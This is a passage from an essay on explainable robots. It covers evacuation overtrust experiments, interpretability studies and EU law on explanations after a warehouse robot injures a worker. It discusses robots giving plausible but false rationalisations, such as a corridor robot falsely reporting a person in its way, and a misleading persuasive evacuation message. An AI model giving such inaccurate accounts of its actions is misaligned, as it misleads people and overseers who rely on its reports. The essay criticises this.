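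Knowing the actual cause of a robot's action matters most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or it may have wrongly believed that somebody told it to let go. The two failures look alike, but people would judge and repair them differently. Arnold and colleagues, like Rudin, separate predicting from explaining, using an example from the philosophy of science. Someone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

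This is why they reject rationalisations. When the corridor robot stops at a reflection and reports that a person was in its way, it could add that it must not touch people. That may be a real building rule, and citing it makes the false account sound more responsible.

The demand for norms is harder to defend than the demand for causes. A robot controlled by an end-to-end network may keep its distance from people because the network was trained on examples in which robots did so, without representing any rule about distance. Arnold and colleagues would want norms to help determine the action and the robot to be able to cite them. But designers can also justify a machine's behaviour. The manufacturer of a lift can explain why its doors reopen when someone is in the way, and few people would insist that the lift itself be able to give the reason. Arnold and colleagues' argument is more convincing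 for robots that must weigh one rule against another, because a designer can't give the reason for every such choice in advance.

In *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) argue that every explanation leaves something out and that people look for plausible stories more than true ones, so a robot's explanations should aim to be plausible. In their view, the robot and the person work out together what is plausible. For example, a library robot might say which past loans led it to recommend a book, and the customer can accept this explanation or ask for more.

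They are right that a complete explanation is impossible and that one nobody understands is useless. But an explanation such as "You borrowed two books by this author" can leave things out without making anything up. Even if the robot and the customer agree on that explanation, their agreement doesn't show that the loans affected the recommendation. The library robot is an easy case for their view because they assume it reports what went into its decision.

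### Following a robot that had already failed

The argument from objection assumes that people who get relevant information will use it. The best-known evidence against this comes from an experiment in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked one they had come in by.

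All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. The researchers then made the robot perform worse in tests with small groups. In one variation, it stopped moving on the way and an experimenter told people that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed its directions. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's directions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit (R&D World, 2016).

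The robot gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't test explanations, but it does show that people who have seen direct evidence that a robot is unreliable may still follow it a few minutes later. It is less clear why they followed it. Robinette and colleagues thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, where nobody was in danger, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself may increase trust, or that frightened people hand over responsibility. But Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Few noticed the exit sign, so some may have followed the robot simply because they were looking at it.

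*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in a simulated office, with about 60 people per message. Everyone first followed the robot on an unnecessary figure-of-eight around some cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd ran in the opposite direction from where the robot pointed.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
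|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asks people to follow it | 22% |
| … "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| … "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| … "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The rises to 22% and 25% could be due to chance, so the evidence that an empty reason works is weak. The last two messages clearly had an effect. The most persuasive one was also misleading, because the robot's exit and the crowd's were equally far away. Nayyar and colleagues call it a good, informative explanation, and it was good at getting people to follow the robot, but the participants had no time to check it. A longer message about the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

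This was a simulation, and the pandemic forced the researchers to postpone their tests with real robots. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that results like these need support from experiments with real robots, since people act differently in an emergency. The 2016 experiment supports this argument, because moving the test from a screen to a smoky hallway reversed the earlier finding.

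### A visible fault that people missed

None of the evacuees saw how the robot made its decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the model's answer. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. The researchers made all versions give the same prices for the flats they compared, so only the presentation differed.

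In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Their average error was $132,000. The other groups' average errors ranged from $206,000 to $261,000, with the highest among people who saw all eight weights of the larger model. By this test, a small readable model is easier to understand, and a larger one with visible weights may be harder to follow than a black box.

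The researchers then showed everyone a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights could see the cause of the error, yet they corrected it less. On average, they valued the flat at $1.48 million with the readable two-feature model, compared with $1.25 million among people with the eight-feature black box. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

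Two further experiments suggest why. The readable version no longer did any harm when people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that people who had just worked out the model's price may have stuck too close to it.

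In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box. But on ordinary flats, where following the predictions would have helped, they followed them no more closely than the black-box group did.

The participants were members of the public pricing flats, so the results may not carry over to engineers inspecting robots. Delfosse and colleagues found their Pong agent's fault by reading its decision tree, but they were looking for faults and had no time limit. A passer-by watching the R5 display, or an operator watching a car's list of detected objects, is more like the people pricing flats. For them, a warning such as "I have not seen an obstacle like this before" may help more than a full view of the plan, provided the robot can detect unusual situations.

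### People explain themselves badly too

Nayyar and colleagues based their empty message on a 1978 psychology study in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason contained no information. People also give poor reasons, as Ehsan and colleagues pointed out when defending rationales. Nobody requires a porter to prove why he stopped in a corridor, so demanding faithful explanations from a delivery robot can look like a double standard.

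One reply is that people need less explanation from each other. Wortham and colleagues note that we understand others partly by projecting our own expectations onto them. The resulting picture doesn't have to be accurate as long as it predicts behaviour well enough to act on. This works fairly well for a porter, but it worked badly for R5, a small robot whose viewers watched it drive around a pen and thought it was making a map.

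We also don't excuse people from explaining their decisions as readily as the objection suggests. A judge has to give reasons, and so does an official who turns down an application. Arnold and colleagues cite the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argues that if a decision would be unacceptable without an explanation, a black box should not make it. This standard is the same for people and machines, and under it many decisions need no explanation from either. For example, Arnold and colleagues accept that the game-playing program AlphaZero can win at chess without explaining its moves.

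Robots are also easier to check than people. Engineers who have kept the sensor data can rerun a robot's policy with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a porter's morning. R5's planner reported its own activity on a very cheap processor. The same policy may be running in thousands of other robots, so one faithful explanation of it can be far more useful than one from a porter. This reply is weaker for end-to-end networks, where finding the cause of a single stop can take many experiments, so it would be unreasonable to demand a full causal account of every movement.

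But the objection only excuses a robot for giving no explanation, not for giving a false one. A porter who misremembers why he stopped has made an honest mistake, while a company that trains a network to produce convincing reasons has chosen to give people those reasons without knowing whether they are true. If the company can't find out why its robot stops, the robot can still tell people what it is for, what it can't do and whom to call. Arnold and colleagues disagree with Papagni and Koeszegi about much else, but both groups want robots to volunteer this kind of basic information.

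## What European law asks about a robot that injures a worker

The woman in the wheelchair whom the corridor robot kept blocking had an ethical claim to know the real reason it did so. Legal claims to an explanation are narrower, and in the European Union (EU) they depend on who is asking, whom they ask and when the robot first went on sale.

Suppose a warehouse uses wheeled robots to move crates. Each robot has a camera and a neural network trained to detect people, and should stop when someone is in its way. A worker carrying a large carton steps out from behind a stack of boxes. One of the robots drives into her and breaks her leg. The manufacturer sold the robot in March 2027, and the collision happens in June.

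On 5 December 2026, none of the EU's new product rules yet covered a robot like this one, so these dates are in the future. The table shows who will be able to ask for what. "Sold" means first placed on the EU market.

| Who asks | Whom | For what | Law | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national authority | The manufacturer | Recorded data on safety decisions | Machinery Regulation | Robots sold from 20 January 2027 |
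| The robot's operators | The robot itself | What it is about to do and why | Machinery Regulation | Robots sold from 20 January 2027 |
| The injured worker | The manufacturer, through a court | Relevant evidence | Product Liability Directive | Robots sold from 9 December 2026 |
| The warehouse company | The manufacturer | Information for using and overseeing the robot's AI | AI Act requirements, moved into the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
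| Someone subject to an automated decision | Whoever is responsible for their data | Meaningful information about its logic | General Data Protection Regulation | Already applies |

### What is left of the AI Act for machinery

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles bear on explanations:

- Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
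- Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a system transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it runs, which includes understanding its limits, overriding it and stopping it.
- Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

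None of these applies directly to the warehouse robot, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the AI Act. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers therefore do not, in principle, need a separate AI Act assessment for a machine.

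The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect both Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include the duties on logs, transparency and oversight, and the Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. A robot sold in March 2027 would predate these requirements.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to this arrangement on behalf of Europe's trade unions. They fear that the Commission will weaken the safeguards, and they point out that technical standards, which manufacturers can use in the meantime, cannot create protections that the law lacks. The uncertainty is real, but the delay is not limited to machinery. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for products that stayed on the original list, such as lifts and medical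 devices, to August 2028.

Workers may lose more because the Commission does not have to carry Article 26 of the AI Act into the new machinery rules. That article requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system and to assign competent people to oversee it. The Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers design machines, so duties on employers would have to come from other laws.

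Article 86 is not on the list either, but it would not have helped with the collision anyway. It covers only the uses of AI named in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and managing workers. It also concerns decisions that a deployer makes based on a system's output, and nobody at the warehouse decided that the robot should drive into her.

Article 86 could help the worker if the company later uses another AI system to assess its staff, the system rates her as careless, and a manager cuts her shifts. She could then ask the company what part the system played in that decision. The high-risk rules for such systems start on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether she could rely on the article before then.

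Post-hoc explanations would have a place under requirements modelled on Articles 13 and 14. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools" as a way to help overseers understand a system's output. Under the same article, overseers should also interpret that output correctly, which is hard to do with an unfaithful heat map.

But both articles suit a system that advises a person better than one that moves by itself. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers its last metre in two-thirds of a second. No overseer could read an explanation in that time, so oversight would have to consist mostly of limits set beforehand, a stop button and a review of the logs afterwards.

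### What the safety authority can read

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots but not ordinary road vehicles, such as the car in the Tempe crash, which fall under other laws.

The regulation requires certain machines to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their safety software and to keep the data for one year. The record resembles the ethical black box, but access to it is much narrower. It serves "exclusively" to show that the machine complies with the regulation, and only a national authority can request it, giving its reasons. Under this rule, neither the injured worker nor her employer has a right to see it.

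Ståhl and Romani imagine a near miss in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake doesn't engage, and the driver brakes just in time. In their example, the driver and the safety representative have no record from which to find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Under the Machinery Regulation, a record might well exist, but they still couldn't demand it.

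It is also uncertain which robots the duty covers. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Elsewhere, the regulation connects self-evolving behaviour with machine learning, which suggests that a trained network counts. A manufacturer could argue that a network no longer evolves if it stops learning before it leaves the factory. If courts accepted that, the duty would not cover many robots with learned vision.

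Assume that this robot is covered. If it detects people with a separate network and stops according to a rule, its record might read:

| Seconds before impact | Object ahead | Distance | Probability of a person | Stop if above | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Carton | 2.0 m | 0.22 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 0.7 | Carton | 1.0 m | 0.31 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 0.3 | Person | 0.4 m | 0.84 | 0.50 | Brake |

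An inspector could see at once that the robot had mistaken the worker for her carton. The inspector wouldn't know why the network made that mistake, but would know which part to test.

An end-to-end robot might have only camera images and wheel commands to record. The regulation does not list the data a manufacturer must keep, so recording these could be enough to comply. The inspector would then need to rerun the exact network, as investigators of an end-to-end car would. Manufacturers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, but the inspector could not rerun the network from version numbers alone.

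A heat map made a week after the collision would not meet the recording duty, because it isn't data from the time of the decision, but it could still help the inspector choose what to test. A sentence that a second network wrote at the moment of impact might meet the duty even if it were false.

Manufacturers of opaque robots have some room to argue. Under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The regulation does not specify whether this means the best record the robot's existing network can produce or the best record a different design could have produced, so an authority would have to decide.

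### A duty to tell operators why

One provision of the Machinery Regulation does require some robots to explain their planned actions to operators. "Where relevant", such a robot must communicate these actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way that operators can understand.

This would not have given the injured worker an explanation, because the provision concerns actions the robot is about to take. It also refers to "operators", who are the people who install, run, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, while someone who walks past with a carton is only an "exposed person".

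The provision also appears under the heading "Ergonomics", in a list of ways to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Even for that purpose, a display like the one on Wortham and colleagues' robot would be a safer way to comply than a merely plausible sentence, because operators who learn false reasons will misjudge where the robot is going next.

Mobile robots that work without constant human control must also give a remote supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of their operation and movement. The robot must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations and must be unable to run when the supervisory function is off. Here too, the supervisor has no right to an explanation of the robot's decisions. If the robot mistakes a worker for a carton, it can't warn anyone that she is in danger, even over a good connection.

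### Suing the manufacturer

The worker's best way to get evidence is to sue. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It counts software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products sold from that date onwards. If the warehouse's robot had gone on sale earlier, the worker would have to rely on a 1985 directive that has no comparable rules on evidence.

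A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. If the product is meant to prevent harm, as a person detector is, they must also consider any failure to prevent it.

The worker must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as medical records and a colleague's account. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.

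She still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the court will presume one or both of these in some situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect.
- She shows that the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The court presumes a defect.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. The court presumes a defect.
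- A defect is established, and the injury is typical of such a defect. The court presumes that the defect caused it.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her despite the disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court presumes the defect, the link or both.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If she had been standing in full view for several seconds, the third presumption might be enough, and nobody would have to explain the network. Because she stepped out suddenly behind a carton, the malfunction is less obvious, and she may need the last presumption. Machine learning is one example of complex technology, according to the recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under those recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. She still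 has to show that a defect is likely, and reports that other robots of the same model had nearly hit people carrying cartons would help.

The directive therefore eases the burden of proof for the injured worker, who is least able to explain the robot. If the court presumes a defect, the manufacturer needs evidence to rebut that presumption.

Suppose the robot was travelling at 1.5 m/s and could brake at 2 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needed 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 0.56 m, to stop. If a reliable record shows that the worker first came into view 0.4 m away, even a perfect detector could not have prevented the contact, though her lawyer could still ask why the robot drove so fast past a blind corner. If she was in view from 2 m, as in the record above, the manufacturer would find the claim much harder to defend against.

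A post-hoc explanation can support either side, but it doesn't replace disclosure, which covers evidence the manufacturer already has. The court may also require a party to present its evidence in an "easily understandable manner". This requirement encourages parties to submit heat maps and tidy summaries, and judges are the audience that Jacovi and Goldberg worried about. If the manufacturer presents a heat map with a bright patch on the worker as proof that the robot detected her, the worker's expert should ask for an erasure test.

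### Evidence that may be missing

The two laws' time limits don't match. The worker has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and who was responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot's safety data to be kept for only one year. If she sees a lawyer in the second year, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the most useful evidence.

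Even in the first year, the manufacturer could argue that the data exists "exclusively" for the authorities. The liability directive makes no exception for such records, so a court might well order their disclosure, but neither law has been tested on this. The data may also be stored on the warehouse's computers. The directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant, and her employer normally wouldn't be the defendant, so she would need another way to get the data under national law.

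The presumption for withholding evidence covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it doesn't apply to data the manufacturer never recorded. The injured worker could try to use a separate presumption by showing that the missing record breaks a mandatory safety rule. But that rule must be intended to protect against the harm she suffered, and the recording rule is meant to help authorities check compliance. She would probably have to rely on the case's technical complexity instead.

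A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may exclude this defence. The test is objective, so it depends on what was discoverable and not on what the company bothered to find out. A company with an opaque network might argue that nobody could have foreseen the carton problem, but it could have tested the detector on a few hundred people with cartons before the sale without understanding the detector's internal activity.

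### Credit scores and collisions

The best-known European right to an explanation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice ruled on automated credit assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an account of how far different personal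 data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This partly answers Rudin's doubt about whether the law requires a faithful explanation. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a convincing account of how credit scores usually work, but still allows post-hoc methods. For example, "With one fewer missed payment, you would have passed" is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Sokol and Vogt defended.

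The right is a poor fit for the collision. A credit agency processes a file about a named person to judge that person, whereas the robot failed to distinguish a person from a box. Its camera images may count as personal data if they identify the worker, but the robot did not assess her or apply any of her personal details.

Calling this failure a "decision" about her is also a stretch. The court has read that word broadly before, holding in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lawyer could argue, correctly, that failing to brake had a significant effect on the worker. But the GDPR's remedies include human review and the right to contest the decision, which can help someone who was refused a phone contract but can't undo an injury like a broken leg.

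Finally, she would have to send her request to whoever is responsible for the data. That is probably her employer, the warehouse company, which may know no more about the network than she does.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a wider package that would amend it and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That package is separate from the Omnibus on AI that moved machinery.

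### IEEE 7001

None of these laws specifies how transparent a system must be. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make transparency measurable. It defines transparency as giving people honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits them. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert witnesses.

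For users, a low level requires little more than good documentation. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it just did something, or what it would do in a given situation. Hayes and Shah's robots answered similar questions. Investigators need recordings instead, so the same robot can have a high level for one audience and a low one for another.

Our warehouse company could have required particular IEEE 7001 levels in its purchase contract, which would have given it a claim against the manufacturer that the Machinery Regulation does not provide. But while following an officially referenced European standard can create a legal presumption that a machine complies with EU law, following IEEE 7001 does not. An assessor would also have to do more than confirm that the robot answers "Why did you do that?", because a rationale generator like Ehsan and colleagues' would always produce an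 answer.

### Does the law prefer readable robots?

On paper, the law favours neither approach. No provision discussed here requires a decision tree or a concept bottleneck, or forbids an end-to-end network. The Omnibus gives the bodies that assess AI systems separate codes for rule-based systems, various kinds of machine learning and generative AI, which clearly implies that all of them will be on the market. Article 14's interpretation tools and the court's counterfactuals are both compatible with explaining an opaque model afterwards.

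Liability law can also be neutral between explaining a robot's decisions after the fact and building robots on representations people can read. A manufacturer can sell a robot that nobody understands, insure itself and compensate a worker the robot injures. But people may never learn why the robot failed to stop, and the other robots in the warehouse will have the same fault.

On the opposite reading, the law favors readable representations because they make compliance cheaper. A manufacturer with a record of the robot's labels, distances and rules can answer an authority's request in an afternoon and may be able to rebut a presumption in court, while one with only images and wheel commands has to pay experts to run experiments that may not give a clear answer. The Machinery Regulation also requires that people be able to correct self-evolving machines at all times to keep them safe, which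 is easier if they can find the faulty rule or threshold.

The strongest evidence for this reading is in the rules on who must check a machine before its sale. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, but "in respect only of those systems". If the manufacturer adds a laser scanner with a fixed rule to stop when anything is within 0.7 m, and that rule keeps people safe while the network only chooses efficient routes, the network should no longer need this assessment. The Omnibus also supports this reading, because AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. An end-to-end network that both chooses the route and avoids people can't be separated into safety and routing parts in this way.

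So the law does seem to favour readability, but more in the safety check than in the robot as a whole. If the scanner triggered a stop, "an object was 0.6 m away" would faithfully explain it, much as with Waymo's rejected paths. The robot's choice of route could remain as opaque as before.

This preference has limits, because a clear record can also prove the worker's case, as the line "Carton, 2.0 m, continue" would. A company's lawyers may therefore advise its engineers to record no more than the law requires. What it requires will depend largely on what the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and on whether the Commission lets anyone besides the authorities read the records.
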